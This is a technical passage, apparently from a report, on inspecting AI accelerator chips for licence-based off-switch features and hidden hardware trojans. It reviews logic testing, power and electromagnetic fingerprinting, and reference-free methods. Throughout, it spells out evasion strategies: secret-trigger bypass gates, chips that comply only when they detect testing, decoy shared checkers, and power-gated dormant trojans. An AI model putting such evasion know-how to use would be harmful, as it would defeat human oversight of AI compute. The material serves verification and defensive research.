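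In *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events*, Jayasena and Mishra adapted the commercial defect-testing software itself by describing each rare value to it as a stuck-at fault. One of their test circuits checks ECDSA signatures, the type Petrie's security blocks use, but it has 107,925 signals and is much larger than the compact version Petrie has in mind. Their method activated 82.3% of the sampled triggers in that circuit. In a RISC-V processor with 497,843 signals, it activated 54.8%, and generating the inputs took more than six days. Both percentages cover only triggers built from the 130 rarest signals, while the processor had 19,481 signals that counted as rare. MERO failed on circuits with more than about 100,000 signals.

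All these methods need the netlist, which the buyer of a finished chip usually does not have. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) tries to test processors without one. The method starts with an open design that has the same or a similar instruction set as the target, and identifies unusual internal events in it, such as a misaligned memory access. A language model then writes short programs to cause each event. If a program fails to compile or does not cause the event, the system returns the error to the model, which tries again. The tester then runs the successful programs on the target processor.

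The programs caused 253 of the 304 rarest events (about 83%) in one target processor and 86 of 101 in another. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which is well behind those available in late 2026, so a newer one might do better. The targets were open designs running in simulation, so Hasan and colleagues could count the events. A tester with a real sealed chip could run the programs but not see which events occurred. The method would be harder to apply to a commercial AI accelerator because there may be no open design close enough to learn from.

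### From benchmark circuits to an accelerator

Popryho and colleagues report that many academic benchmarks have 1,000 to 10,000 gates, while production netlists have 1 million to 100 million. They warn that detectors that do well on the small circuits often fail on industrial designs. The illustrative accelerator from the previous section, with 100 billion transistors, would have around 25 billion gates at four transistors per gate, though much of a real chip is memory. That gate count is about 50,000 times the number of signals in Jayasena and Mishra's largest processor. The number of possible triggers grows even faster than the number of signals. There are about 20 million ways to choose four signals from 150 rare ones, and about 4 × 10^22 ways to choose four from a million.

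A single security block is much easier to test. It has 50,000 transistors, or roughly 12,500 gates, which is about half the size of the MIPS processor that Gohil and colleagues tested. A verifier with the netlist could probably generate a thorough set of inputs for one block and reuse it on all 2,000. These inputs would help find small trojans inside the blocks, but not a bypass elsewhere on the chip.

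Logic testing also depends heavily on access to the chip's internal state. MERO and most of its successors assume "full scan", meaning the tester can set and read every register through the wiring that designers add for factory tests. Jayasena and Mishra tested ten encryption circuits with and without this access and measured how many rarely used branches of the design code their test inputs reached. With full scan, the inputs reached every such branch within 11 seconds. Without it, they reached between 20% and 75% of the branches in nine of the ten circuits, after runs of 4 to 17 hours. The method would therefore be much less effective for an inspector who receives chips with the test access already disabled.

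### A test plan for the off-switch

The trigger of a governance feature is documented, so a verifier can test it directly instead of searching for rare signals. Petrie does not set out such tests, but a verifier could base them on the specified behaviour of the security blocks. Petrie's licences have no expiry date, so "expired" here means that the block has used up the allowance and issued a new nonce (the random number that each licence must match).

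| Authorisation | What the tester does | What a correct block does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Switches the chip on and requests an operation without sending a licence | Refuses, because the allowance starts at zero |
| Valid | Sends a licence for the current nonce, worth 1,000 operations | Performs 1,000 operations and refuses the next |
| Expired | Sends the same licence again after the block has issued a new nonce | Refuses, and the allowance stays at zero |
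| Forged | Sends a licence signed with the wrong key, one signed for another block's nonce, and one with a single bit changed | Rejects all three |

This makes six tests per block, or 12,000 for the 2,000 blocks. The authoriser would have to supply genuine licences for the tests, preferably with small allowances so that they run out quickly.

The tester also has to test each block's connection separately. Several blocks should control each route through the chip, and any one of them can stop the data. If the tester withheld all 2,000 licences at once, a disconnected block would go unnoticed because the other blocks on its route would still stop the computation. The tester should instead license every block except one, check that the operations depending on that block fail, and repeat this for each of the 2,000 blocks.

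Further tests would look for routes that no block controls. The tester would withhold every licence and try each documented instruction and data path, and anything that ran would be a failure. These tests can cover only the routes the tester knows about, so they would not replace the layout audit that Petrie recommends.

The maker would have to design the chip to support these tests. The tester needs a way to send a licence to one chosen block, and the communication circuits must keep working while the rest of the chip is stopped. The tester should also supply the computations and check the numerical results, since a status message is weak evidence that a unit has stopped.

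### What a pass shows about presence and connection

If the chip passes, something in it can distinguish genuine licences from forged ones. It cannot rely on a stored list of correct answers, because each licence must match a new random number. This would rule out the crudest form of cheating, in which the maker leaves the feature out.

A chip might pass all 12,000 tests without containing 2,000 separate blocks. In Petrie's main design, a block contains a public key but no secret, so any circuit with the same key could do the checking. One shared checker, or firmware on one of the chip's small processors, could handle the licences for every supposed block. An attacker would then have only one checker to defeat. An inspector would need images of the chip, or some other physical evidence, to tell the two designs apart.

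Testing gives better evidence about whether the feature is connected to the computations it is meant to control. When the tester withdraws one licence and a computation fails, the tester has seen the feature control that computation. If this happens for every block and every documented route, the feature governs all the ordinary ways of using the chip, at least under the test conditions.

### Why a pass cannot exclude an unknown trigger

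Take the licence check with a hidden bypass from the first section:

E = R AND (L OR T)

While the secret trigger T is 0, this chip obeys the licence signal L in every planned test. A chip with a dormant bypass is therefore as likely as a genuine chip to pass, and repeating the same tests would not help. Formal checks that cover a fixed number of clock cycles can similarly miss a trojan that activates later. In *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification*, Nahiyan, Sadi and colleagues evaded one such check by making a trojan wait about a million cycles.

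The tester could try to find T by brute force. If T becomes 1 when a 64-bit register holds one secret value, there are 2^64 values to try. At a billion tests a second this would take

2^64 / 10^9 ≈ 1.8 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 585 years

A state could shorten this by testing many chips at once. With 10,000 identical chips, it could try every value in about three weeks. But the attacker can easily lengthen the secret, and trying every 128-bit value on the same 10,000 chips would take about a billion billion years. The calculation also assumes that the tester knows which register to try and that a single value is enough, when the trigger could need a sequence of values.

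MERO would not help much with this trigger. Each bit of the register is 0 about half the time, so none of the 64 signals is rare, although the chance of all 64 matching is 0.5^64. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that conventional tests will catch triggers made from common signals, which is reasonable for four signals but not for 64. Jayasena and Mishra suggest that engineers add suspicious signals to the target list by hand, but the engineers would need some idea of which signals to suspect.

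The search is much easier if the bypass is already in the netlist that the verifier receives. T is then one of the rare signals on the list, and a solver may work out the secret value from the circuit without guessing. Jayasena and Mishra note that activating each rare signal once would be enough to trigger a trojan of this kind. Even this approach fails if the bypass is a second public key, as in the previous section's example, because finding an input that activates it means forging a signature. A reviewer would then have to notice the extra key in the design.

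Anyone using rare-signal tests to look for a bypass should run them with the licence withheld. If L is 1, then L OR T is 1 whatever the value of T, and the chip behaves normally even when an input activates the bypass. With L at 0, the chip should run nothing in any test, so the tester needs no list of expected outputs and any computation is a warning. Some triggers might depend on activity that occurs only while the chip is computing. To cover some of these, the tester could run licensed work first, let the licence expire and then request more work.

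### Chips that behave well only during tests

A chip could also detect that someone is testing it. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, exposed by regulators in 2015, recognised emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. A licence test might be just as recognisable, since it involves unusually small allowances, deliberate forgeries and a regular order of requests. A chip could enforce licences strictly when it detects this pattern and ignore them at other times, so it would pass every test without restricting ordinary use.

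The shared checker described above would be another form of imitation, because the responses do not depend on the hardware the tester believes is producing them. Both cases are possible because a functional test samples behaviour, and more than one circuit can produce the same behaviour in the sample.

The verifier can make imitation harder by making the tests look like normal use. For example, it could let licences lapse at random moments during long, realistic AI workloads, with the normal allowances and software. Testing chips on the verifier's own boards would also prevent an outside signal from switching a chip to compliant behaviour during tests. These steps would help against a chip designed to detect signs of a test, but not against one whose trojan activates only when it receives a secret value. Researchers have also designed self-tests that are harder to imitate, which a later section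 describes alongside infrared inspection.

Logic tests can help detect a trojan even when they activate it only partly. An input that sets some of the trigger's signals to their rare values can make the added gates switch. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest measuring the chip's power consumption while applying MERO's inputs, so that a tester might notice the extra circuitry without finding the full trigger.

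## Power and electromagnetic fingerprinting: the 2007 experiment and its successors

*Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007), by Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues, describes the first attempt to detect trojans from the power consumption of a chip, or integrated circuit (IC). Power readings can reveal a trojan even if nobody finds its trigger, provided the tester can distinguish the trojan's effect from process variation.

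### Destroying a few chips to judge the rest

Agrawal and colleagues proposed a scheme with two stages. The verifier first builds a fingerprint from a few chips and destroys them to confirm that they are genuine, then compares all the other chips with the fingerprint. UNM's *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of slides from a university course, and Tehranipoor and Koushanfar, in *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection*, describe the steps:

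1. Run a fixed set of inputs on a few chips and record the power each one uses. Electromagnetic emission or temperature could serve instead.
2. Repeat the measurements, average them to reduce noise, and calculate the fingerprint.
3. Take the same chips apart layer by layer and compare each layer with the original masks.
4. If the layers match, run the same inputs on every other chip and flag any chip whose readings do not fit the fingerprint.

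Destroying a sample by itself proves little about the remaining chips because, as Tehranipoor and Koushanfar point out, an attacker may put a trojan into only part of a batch. Step 4 is meant to catch the altered chips without damaging the ones it tests.

Rival states could use this scheme to obtain a golden chip that both trust. The verifier could choose the reference chips at random and supervise their dismantling, so it would not have to take the prover's word that they are genuine. The comparison would still miss a bypass already in the layout file. The sample would also have to represent all the chips produced. If the reference chips all came from one wafer, genuine chips from other wafers might not match the fingerprint and would raise false alarms.

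### Four parts of a power reading

Tehranipoor and Koushanfar divide each power measurement into four parts. In symbols, the reading from chip i at time t is

x_i(t) = s(t) + v_i(t) + n(t) + h(t)

- **s(t)** is the common signal, which is the same in every genuine chip given the same inputs.
- **v_i(t)** is the effect of process variation. It differs between chips but stays the same when the tester repeats the measurement on one chip.
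- **n(t)** is measurement noise, which changes with every reading.
- **h(t)** is the trojan's contribution, which is zero in a genuine chip.

Averaging M readings makes the random noise √M times smaller than in a single reading. If the noise in one reading is 1% of the chip's power, averaging a million readings reduces it to 0.001%. Averaging doesn't reduce process variation, because v_i(t) is the same in every reading. UNM therefore describes the whole problem as finding a trojan's signal hidden in process variation.

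The same slides give a formula for the power itself:

P = (½CV² + QV) × f × N + I_leak × V

C is the electrical capacitance that the gates charge and discharge, V the supply voltage, Q the charge lost each time a gate switches, f the clock frequency, and N the amount of switching. The last term is leakage, which depends on the number of gates, not on how often they switch. Slowing the clock shrinks the first term but not the leakage, so a tester can estimate the two separately by measuring at a fast and a slow clock speed. A dormant trojan adds to the leakage, and its trigger may also add some switching as it checks for its activation condition.

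### Separating a trojan from process variation

A tester can detect a trojan even when its effect on power is smaller than the process variation. Suppose, for example, that the tester measures power at two moments during a computation. In a genuine chip the second reading is always twice the first, but some chips use more power overall than others.

| Chip | First reading | Second reading | Total | Second reading − 2 × first |
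|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine A | 95 | 190 | 285 | 0 |
| Genuine B | 100 | 200 | 300 | 0 |
| Genuine C | 105 | 210 | 315 | 0 |
| Altered D | 98 | 199 | 297 | 3 |

Chip D contains a trojan that adds 3 units at the second moment. Its total falls within the genuine chips' range of 285 to 315, but its value in the last column sets it apart from the others. That column shows what remains after removing the pattern in which genuine chips vary.

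Agrawal and colleagues did the same with much longer recordings, using a statistical technique called the Karhunen-Loève expansion. The tester subtracts the average genuine recording from each genuine chip's recording and calculates the patterns in which the chips differ, ranked from most to least variation. The tester then measures how strongly each pattern appears in the suspect chip's recording. The useful patterns are those in which genuine chips barely differ, because process variation is unlikely to explain a large difference there.

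This works only if the trojan's signal has a different shape from process variation. In the example, a trojan that added 1 unit at the first moment and 2 at the second would leave the last column at zero, so the chip would look like a genuine one that uses slightly more power.

### The 2007 results

Agrawal and colleagues simulated the power consumption of circuits for two kinds of encryption, AES and RSA. They added trojans whose triggers either counted clock cycles or compared a signal with a chosen value. According to UNM, the trojans ranged from 10% to 0.01% of the circuit's size, and the simulated process variation was ±2%, ±5% or ±7.5%. The method detected trojans between 0.1% and 0.01% of the main circuit's size.

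Jin and Makris later agreed, in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, that simple power analysis had failed in these experiments and that the projection helped. But they argued that the projection works best when the trojan is fairly large and process variation fairly low. With variation of 7.5%, which they considered possible in modern production, they expected power fingerprinting to miss small trojans in complicated designs.

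The percentages are also less impressive for larger chips. A trojan of 0.01% is 10 gates in a circuit of 100,000, but 2.5 million in an accelerator of 25 billion. A bypass needs roughly the same number of gates whatever the size of the chip. Simulations also leave out many practical problems, including temperature changes and imperfect measuring equipment.

### How much process variation hides

Kocabas and Bayrakci tested a less favourable case in *Quantification of Power Based Hardware Trojan Detection Under Realistic Variations*. They argue that much of the earlier research used either unrealistic models of process variation or large trojans that were easy to find. Their model includes variation between chips and within each chip, with neighbouring transistors varying in similar ways, as they do in real production.

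The main test circuit was a 64-bit adder equivalent to 576 small gates. The trojan had two gates, about 0.35% of the total. Kocabas and Bayrakci simulated 500 genuine adders and 500 with the trojan, and chose the input that best revealed the trojan from 64 random inputs. With one power supply for the whole adder, readings from the two groups overlapped completely.

They then divided the adder into regions and measured each region's supply separately. Using four or 16 regions was not enough to detect the trojan. With 64 regions, the energy used by the region containing the trojan separated the altered adders from the genuine ones. The energy used by a neighbouring region did not separate them, and neither did the energy used by the trojan's region when they used a different input.

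This trojan was at least 3.5 times larger, as a share of the circuit, than the smallest ones that Agrawal and colleagues detected. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Kocabas and Bayrakci modelled stronger variation and looked only at power and total energy. They did not try the 2007 projection, which might have found the trojan with fewer regions. Their experiment still gives good reason to measure small regions.

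It also gives a rough idea of how small those regions would have to be. The 64 regions had about nine gates each, and when Kocabas and Bayrakci repeated the test on a 16-bit adder, they again needed regions of about nine gates. At four transistors per gate, each region has 36 transistors, so one 50,000-transistor security block would need about 1,400 regions, and the illustrative accelerator of 100 billion transistors would need 2.8 billion. Kocabas and Bayrakci designed a switching circuit that measures one region at a time and needs as few as two extra pins, but switching 2.8 billion regions separately is not feasible. The method might be worthwhile for a few important circuits, such as the wires that carry the enable signals.

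Measuring signal delay is another way to keep the rest of the chip from masking a small change. Jin and Makris simulated a DES encryption circuit of about 3,150 gates and measured the delay at 64 outputs for each of 163 inputs, which gave 10,432 delays per chip. One kind of trojan compared two signals and changed another when they matched. It occupied 0.13% of the circuit, but it added a gate to the path of the signal it changed, which delayed that signal. The method detected all trojans of this kind despite variation of 7.5%. A trojan that read signals without altering any was harder to detect.

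The OR-gate bypass from the earlier licence-check example would also add a gate to the signal path between the licence circuit and the arithmetic units. If the tester could time that path, the rest of the accelerator would hardly affect the measurement. The method needs a good reference, though. Jin and Makris built their fingerprint from 990 simulated genuine chips and say that real reference chips would have to be reverse-engineered afterwards. Destroying 990 data-centre accelerators this way would be very expensive.

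### Local measurements and field probes

A measurement at the power supply adds up the current of every circuit on the chip and misses fast events. Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues explain in *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans* that capacitance on the chip smooths out rapid changes before they reach the supply pins. A trigger that switches for a fraction of a clock cycle may therefore leave little trace at the pins.

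One improvement is to measure the current at several supply connections, since each mostly feeds the circuits near it. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe a method that also adds up the charge over many inputs. If a trojan draws slightly more charge each time, the difference from a golden chip grows until an instrument can detect it. The tester must first allow for the most extreme genuine chip, so a trojan whose effect stays within the range of genuine chips remains hidden.

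An electromagnetic probe is a small coil or antenna held close to the chip. Changing currents create changing magnetic fields, which are strongest near the wires that carry the current. The probe therefore responds most to the circuits below it, and it can pick up faster changes than a supply measurement can. A tester can move the probe across the chip to map where activity happens. However, nearby electronics also emit fields, which add noise to the measurement.

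Some designers put the sensors on the chip itself. *Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization* (2024) describes an array of such sensors that gives finer readings than external probes and can monitor the chip while it runs. In an agreement between rivals, the prover would build these sensors, so the verifier would have to inspect them too.

### Electromagnetic tests on real chips

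Nguyen and colleagues tested two electromagnetic methods on FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays). Because a user can reconfigure an FPGA's circuits after manufacture, the researchers could load a genuine and an altered design onto the same physical chip. The genuine design was an AES encryption circuit. They added three trojans, one at a time, with triggers of 0.27% or 0.28% of the circuit's size, and placed each one where it would be hard to detect.

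In the first method, backscattering, the tester sends a radio signal at the chip and measures the reflection. When transistors switch, they change the chip's electrical impedance, which slightly changes the reflected signal. The tester measures the signal's strength at 35 multiples of the clock frequency and divides each value by the one before it. Moving the probe even a little changes all the strengths together, and taking ratios mostly cancels that change. If a chip's ratios differ too much in total from those of a genuine chip, the test raises an alarm.

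Nguyen and colleagues built the fingerprint on one board and tested nine others, measuring each design 20 times per board. All 180 measurements of the genuine circuit passed, and all 540 measurements of circuits with a dormant trojan raised an alarm.

The same analysis performed much worse when they applied it to the more common type of measurement, which records the fields that the chip emits by itself. With no false alarms, it detected 70% of the measurements in which a trojan was active and only 15% of those in which it was dormant. When they lowered the threshold enough to catch every dormant trojan, half of the genuine measurements also raised alarms.

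When Nguyen and colleagues shrank one of the triggers to 0.15% of the AES circuit, backscattering still detected every dormant trojan, but its accuracy fell sharply at 0.08%. Shrinking the payload made little difference, since a dormant payload does almost nothing. A trigger far from its input signals was easier to detect because its wires were longer.

The results are strong evidence that the method can handle differences between ordinary chips of one model. But ten FPGA boards are a small sample, and Nguyen and colleagues left tests on chips with permanently fixed circuits to future work. They also used a known genuine chip as the reference. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) describes a later method that doesn't use a reference chip. It turns electromagnetic recordings into images of frequency over time and looks for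 trojans in them.

### Measuring a data-centre accelerator

These experiments used small circuits, so their implications for a data-centre accelerator have to be inferred from how such accelerators are built. Cooling is one obstacle. An accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 can use around 700 watts, and a metal heat spreader or cooling plate presses against the chip to carry the heat away. The metal weakens rapidly changing fields and keeps the probe at a distance. The inspector could remove the metal and run the chip slowly or in short bursts without overheating it. Many governance features would still work at low speed, so this restriction may not matter much.

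As a rule of thumb, a probe can't separate two sources that are much closer together than its distance from them. The table is for the illustrative accelerator, with an assumed area of 800 square millimetres and evenly spread transistors. It is based on the simplification that the probe measures a square patch as wide as its distance from the circuits.

| Measurement | Transistors included | Share of one security block | Share of one added OR gate |
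|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the whole chip | 100 billion | 0.00005% | 0.000000006% |
| Probe 2 mm away | 500 million | 0.01% | 0.0000012% |
| Probe 0.1 mm away | 1.25 million | 4% | 0.0005% |

By the standards of the earlier experiments, a block would be easy to detect with a probe 0.1 millimetres away. To get that close, the inspector would probably have to open the package and thin the silicon, because many large chips are mounted upside down, with their transistors facing the package. Covering the whole chip would take 80,000 probe positions, or about nine days at ten seconds each. A single OR gate would still be only about one-twentieth the size of the smallest trojans in the 2007 simulations.

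Stacked memory can also interfere with the measurements. Most current AI accelerators have several stacks of memory chips beside the main chip in the same package. The stacks leave the top of the main chip accessible, but their activity adds to the measured fields and, depending on the wiring, to the measured current. The inspector could limit this by running tests that use only the small memories inside the main chip. If a manufacturer put the memory on top of the main chip, a probe above the package would mostly pick up signals from the memory.

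High power draw makes whole-chip readings even harder. At 700 watts, 0.01% of the power is 70 milliwatts. A busy accelerator's consumption can change by much more than that when its workload or temperature changes, and the board's voltage regulators add further fluctuations. Leakage rises as the chip warms, so two readings taken minutes apart could differ even if the circuit did the same work. Testing an idle chip at a steady temperature would avoid much of this variation.

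### Applying the 2007 sensitivity to the security blocks

When a suspect chip lacks a governance feature that the reference chips contain, h(t) is negative instead of positive. The 2,000 security blocks together make up 0.1% of the illustrative accelerator, which is at the upper end of the detection limit of 0.01% to 0.1% reported in 2007. A whole-chip power fingerprint might therefore just detect that the entire feature was missing.

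At the better end of that range, a verifier could detect a change of 10 million transistors, equal to 200 blocks, so a cheat could leave out 199 blocks unnoticed. Adding an OR gate to every block would amount to less than 1/800 of the smallest detectable change.

The measurements on real chips suggest a less favourable detection limit. Backscattering reliably detected triggers 0.15% the size of the AES circuit but not those 0.08% its size, and the complete governance feature falls between the two. This comparison is rough because a trigger's signal depends on its wiring and activity as well as its size. A cheat could also replace the missing blocks with simple circuits that use a similar amount of power.

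### Switching a known feature on and off

A verifier looking for a governance feature has an advantage over someone looking for a trojan, because the verifier knows how to activate the feature. The verifier can measure the same chip with the feature active and inactive, then subtract one measurement from the other. This conclusion is an inference from the signal model.

Let f_i(t) be the power that the feature's circuits use when they are active in chip i. If the rest of the chip does exactly the same thing in both measurements, then

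Active: x_i(t) = s(t) + v_i(t) + h(t) + f_i(t) + noise

Inactive: x_i(t) = s(t) + v_i(t) + h(t) + noise

Difference = f_i(t) + noise

Subtraction cancels both the common signal and the process variation in the rest of the chip. The feature's own circuits still vary, but the effect is small. Suppose the chip uses 70 watts when idle and the whole feature uses 0.7 watts when active. A 5% variation in idle power between chips would be 3.5 watts, five times the feature's signal. After subtraction, a 5% variation in the feature's power would be only 0.035 watts.

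Keeping everything else the same takes some care, because withdrawing every licence from a busy accelerator would stop its arithmetic units, and power would fall by far more than the feature itself uses. A better test would leave the arithmetic units idle throughout. The signature checker makes up nearly all of a security block, so the tester could send the block a forged licence and measure the power used to check and reject it. The tester would not need the authoriser's help to do this. For the inactive measurement, the tester would send a message of the same length to an address that no block uses, so that the chip's communication circuits did similar work.

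If each reading had 0.07 watts of random noise, the 0.7-watt signal from all 2,000 blocks running at once would be easy to see. A single block would use about 0.35 milliwatts, 1/200 of the noise. Averaging the differences between two million pairs of readings would reduce the noise to about 0.07 milliwatts, a fifth of the block's signal. A fast instrument could collect these readings fairly quickly, but slow changes in temperature do not average out like random noise. The tester should switch rapidly between measuring with the block active and inactive, so that temperature changes affect both sets of readings equally.

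Some experiments support parts of this idea. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) notes that comparing a chip with itself removes the need for a golden chip and reduces the effect of differences between chips. The next section covers methods that do this for trojans, which is harder because the tester doesn't know how to turn a trojan on.

The closest test on manufactured chips is a 2010 experiment that UNM describes. Aarestad and colleagues built 45 chips with transistors that could imitate a trojan's leakage current, and switched them on one at a time in nine places. They measured the current at four supply connections, and their reference was the same chips' readings with all the imitation trojans off. Before correcting for differences in the power wiring, they missed many of the smaller currents, which ranged from 8 to 62 microamps.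 They detected more after calibrating with extra circuits under each connection. They compared each reading with the range found across all 45 chips, rather than directly subtracting each chip's own off-state reading. The experiment still shows that tests on real chips can use a circuit's off state as a reference.

### Presence, connection and hidden bypasses

If power use rises when the tester sends a licence, something in the chip is reacting to the licence. The size and duration of the rise can help show whether it comes from the declared feature. Checking the licence's signature takes a known series of calculations, and the power they use depends partly on the numbers involved. The tester could use the layout file to simulate these calculations for many licences and see whether the chip's power follows the predicted pattern each time. A decoy would have to do much of the same calculation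 to imitate the pattern closely.

A local probe could also expose a single shared checker posing as 2,000 separate blocks, which ordinary logic tests cannot do. If the blocks are real, sending a licence to each should produce activity at its position in the layout file. With a shared checker, the main activity would be in the same place every time. Without a probe, the tester could send forged licences to all the blocks at once. Real blocks would process them in parallel, whereas a shared checker of the same speed would take about 2,000 times as long. A faster shared checker would reduce this difference, so the probe would give better evidence.

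Fingerprinting provides little evidence of whether the feature is connected. The disconnected licence circuit in the first section's example would still use the normal amount of power, so the verifier would still need the tests that withdraw one licence at a time. A power reading would be useful in those tests as a second source of evidence, because a chip that reports it has stopped but still uses hundreds of watts is probably still computing.

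The on-off comparison is even less useful for finding a hidden bypass. A dormant bypass contributes h(t) to both measurements, so subtracting one from the other removes it along with the process variation. To find it, the verifier would have to go back to comparing different chips, where process variation remains and a few extra gates are far below the detection limit.

An attacker can make the bypass even harder to detect by cutting its power while it is dormant. In *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, Jin and Sullivan built a trojan that does this with power gating, a standard technique for unused circuits, and found that it could escape advanced fingerprinting while dormant. An attacker can also make an active trojan look like normal variation. *Silicon Demonstration Of Hardware Trojan Design And Detection In Wireless Cryptographic Ics* reports measurements on 40 manufactured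 chips with two trojans that leaked a secret key through small changes in a radio transmission. The changes stayed within the specification's allowance for process variation, and normal production tests could not detect them.

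## Detection without a trusted reference chip

Most of the power and electromagnetic methods described so far need a golden chip, or readings from one. Researchers have proposed many methods that need neither, which they often call "golden-free". The examiner still has to decide what a genuine chip's readings should look like, and must therefore trust something else, such as another part of the same chip, a computer model or the majority of the chips tested.

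### Why there may be no golden chip

A change to the masks or the layout file appears in every chip made from them. Li, Davoodi and Tehranipoor point out in *A Sensor-Assisted Self-Authentication Framework for Hardware Trojan Detection* that there may then be no trojan-free chips. The verifier could discover the change by taking a few chips apart, but would still have no trojan-free chips to measure.

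Another option is to have a trusted foundry make a few reference chips. *LASCA* (Vakil, Behnia and colleagues, 2020) explains why this rarely works. Only one or a few foundries offer the most advanced processes, and the customer may trust none of them. A small batch is usually too expensive. A chip from a different foundry would also be a poor reference, because transistors behave differently electrically under each foundry's process. These problems are especially serious for AI accelerators, which use the most advanced processes.

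According to Hasan and colleagues, existing detection methods require a trusted reference design, full access to the chip's design, or changes to the design that make checking easier. The buyer of a commercial chip usually has none of these, but an agreement between states could require access to the design or added checking circuits.

### Comparing one region with another

*Self-Referencing* (Du, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2010) proposed using one region of a chip as the reference for another. Process variation tends to affect neighbouring regions in similar ways. If a chip's transistors switch at an unusually low voltage, both its adder and its subtractor will draw more current than usual, so the ratio between the two currents will hardly change. A trojan in the subtractor raises only the subtractor's current, so it changes the ratio.

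In simplified form, the current of region i is

I_i ≈ c × n_i

where n_i is the number of gates switching in the region and c depends on how that particular chip turned out. Du and colleagues compare two regions using a quantity they call the slope:

S_ij = (I_i − I_j) / I_i ≈ (n_i − n_j) / n_i

The factor c cancels, so genuine chips should have nearly the same slope even if their currents differ. Random differences between individual gates do not cancel, but they largely average out when many gates switch together. In the simulations, 50 gates were enough for this.

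The full method has five steps:

1. Divide the circuit into regions that the tester can activate one at a time.
2. Choose inputs that keep one region busy and the others quiet. Within each region, use MERO to favour inputs that activate rare signals.
3. Measure the current of each region and calculate the slope for every pair.
4. Subtract the expected slopes, square the differences and add them up.
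5. Flag the chip if the total exceeds a threshold.

Du and colleagues simulated two circuits, a 32-bit arithmetic unit and a digital filter, each divided into four regions. The trojans occupied less than 0.01% of the area, and the transistors' switching voltage varied by up to 20%. The method detected 94.1% of the altered arithmetic units and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the genuine ones. For the filter, the figures were 93.4% and 2.3%.

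Another test used ten FPGAs programmed as a small processor. Two contained a trojan occupying 0.08% of the area, and the method identified both and located the trojan in the subtractor. The test is weak evidence about false alarms because all eight genuine chips were used to set the threshold. The only genuine chips then tested were two of those eight, so neither could have exceeded it.

The threshold also shows that the method still needs a reference. An adder and a subtractor have different numbers of gates, so the examiner needs to know the expected slope between them, which Du and colleagues obtained from golden chips or simulations. Their method reduces the problem of process variation, but the examiner must still trust a chip or a model.

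### Two thousand identical blocks

Comparing identical regions avoids this difficulty. If two regions have the same design, n_i equals n_j and the expected slope is zero, so the tester doesn't need a golden chip to find it. *SeMIA* (2015) applies this idea by comparing the currents of similar neighbouring structures, such as processor cores or repeated parts of an adder. The method requires no added circuitry and works on existing chips. In simulations, it identified over 98% of recycled chips (used chips resold as new). That figure does not cover trojans, though *SeMIA* also tests the method against trojans on FPGAs.

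The illustrative accelerator from earlier sections has 2,000 security blocks of 50,000 transistors each, which seems ideal for this kind of comparison. The tester could send a forged licence to each block in turn, record the current the block draws while checking the signature, and compare it with the median of all 2,000, from which a missing or altered block should differ clearly.

A changed block is easier to spot when genuine blocks vary less. If each gate's current varied randomly by 6%, the total for a block of 12,500 gates would vary by 6%/√12,500, or about 0.05%. Differences in temperature, supply voltage and position could easily raise this to 1%. The table shows how many standard deviations a changed block would be from the median in each case, ignoring measurement noise.

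| Change to one block | Share of the block | If blocks vary by 1% | If blocks vary by 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block missing | 100% | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2,500 transistors added | 5% | 5 | 100 |
| One OR gate added | 0.012% | 0.012 | 0.24 |

If the variation follows a bell curve, a threshold of five standard deviations would raise a false alarm for about one genuine chip in 900. The test would easily detect a missing block, and probably a second signature checker. It would miss the OR-gate bypass even with the lower variation.

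Some of Petrie's recommendations would make the blocks harder to compare. The blocks control different kinds of essential logic, so only their signature checkers, counters and random number generators are alike. Petrie also suggests producing several physical layouts from one design, and making the blocks perform critical checks at random times so that an attacker cannot disrupt them all at once. The tester would have to compare only blocks that share a layout, and align their recordings first.

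Petrie also recommends that blocks containing secret keys use circuits that even out their power consumption and electromagnetic emission. This would make it harder for an attacker to read a key from the emissions, but would also hide differences that an inspector wants to measure. Petrie's main design stores only a public key, so it does not need this protection and is better suited to inspection.

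### When every block has the same bypass

Comparing the blocks with one another cannot detect the same change in all of them. Suppose each genuine block has 12,500 gates and sits next to an unrelated circuit of 10,000 gates. Suppose also that a cheat adds 500 gates to one block or to every block. For simplicity, every gate draws the same current.

| Case | Gates in block 1 | Gates in block 2 | Slope between the blocks | Slope between block 1 and the unrelated circuit |
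|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine chip | 12,500 | 12,500 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Block 1 altered | 13,000 | 12,500 | 0.038 | 0.231 |
| Every block altered | 13,000 | 13,000 | 0 | 0.231 |

When every block has the extra gates, the slope between blocks returns to zero, as in a genuine chip. The comparison with the unrelated circuit still reveals the change, but only if the tester knows that the value should be 0.200. That number has to come from a trojan-free design or a golden chip.

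Altering every copy of the block is also the most likely form of cheating before manufacture, because one edit to the block's design changes them all. Altering only some copies would create two visibly different groups, so an attacker who expects an inspector to compare the copies has good reason to alter them all.

Self-comparison is more useful when the inspector trusts the maker and worries about tampering after sale. Someone who cuts or rewires individual blocks with an ion beam is unlikely to alter thousands of them in exactly the same way, so the blocks would probably show irregular differences if each edit changed the current enough to measure.

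The same limitation applies to comparisons between chips, which might reveal a bypass in 1,000 of 10,000 chips but not one in all 10,000.

### Comparing a chip with itself at another time

*Golden-Free Hardware Trojan Detection with High Sensitivity Under Process Noise* (Hoque, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2017) describes a test that compares a chip's current at two different times. The tester puts the circuit into a known state, applies a fixed series of inputs and records the current, then returns the circuit to the same state, usually by a different route, and repeats the inputs and the recording. A circuit without a trojan switches the same way both times, so only measurement noise should differ. A trojan that contains a counter will have moved to a new state by the second recording, so its current will differ.

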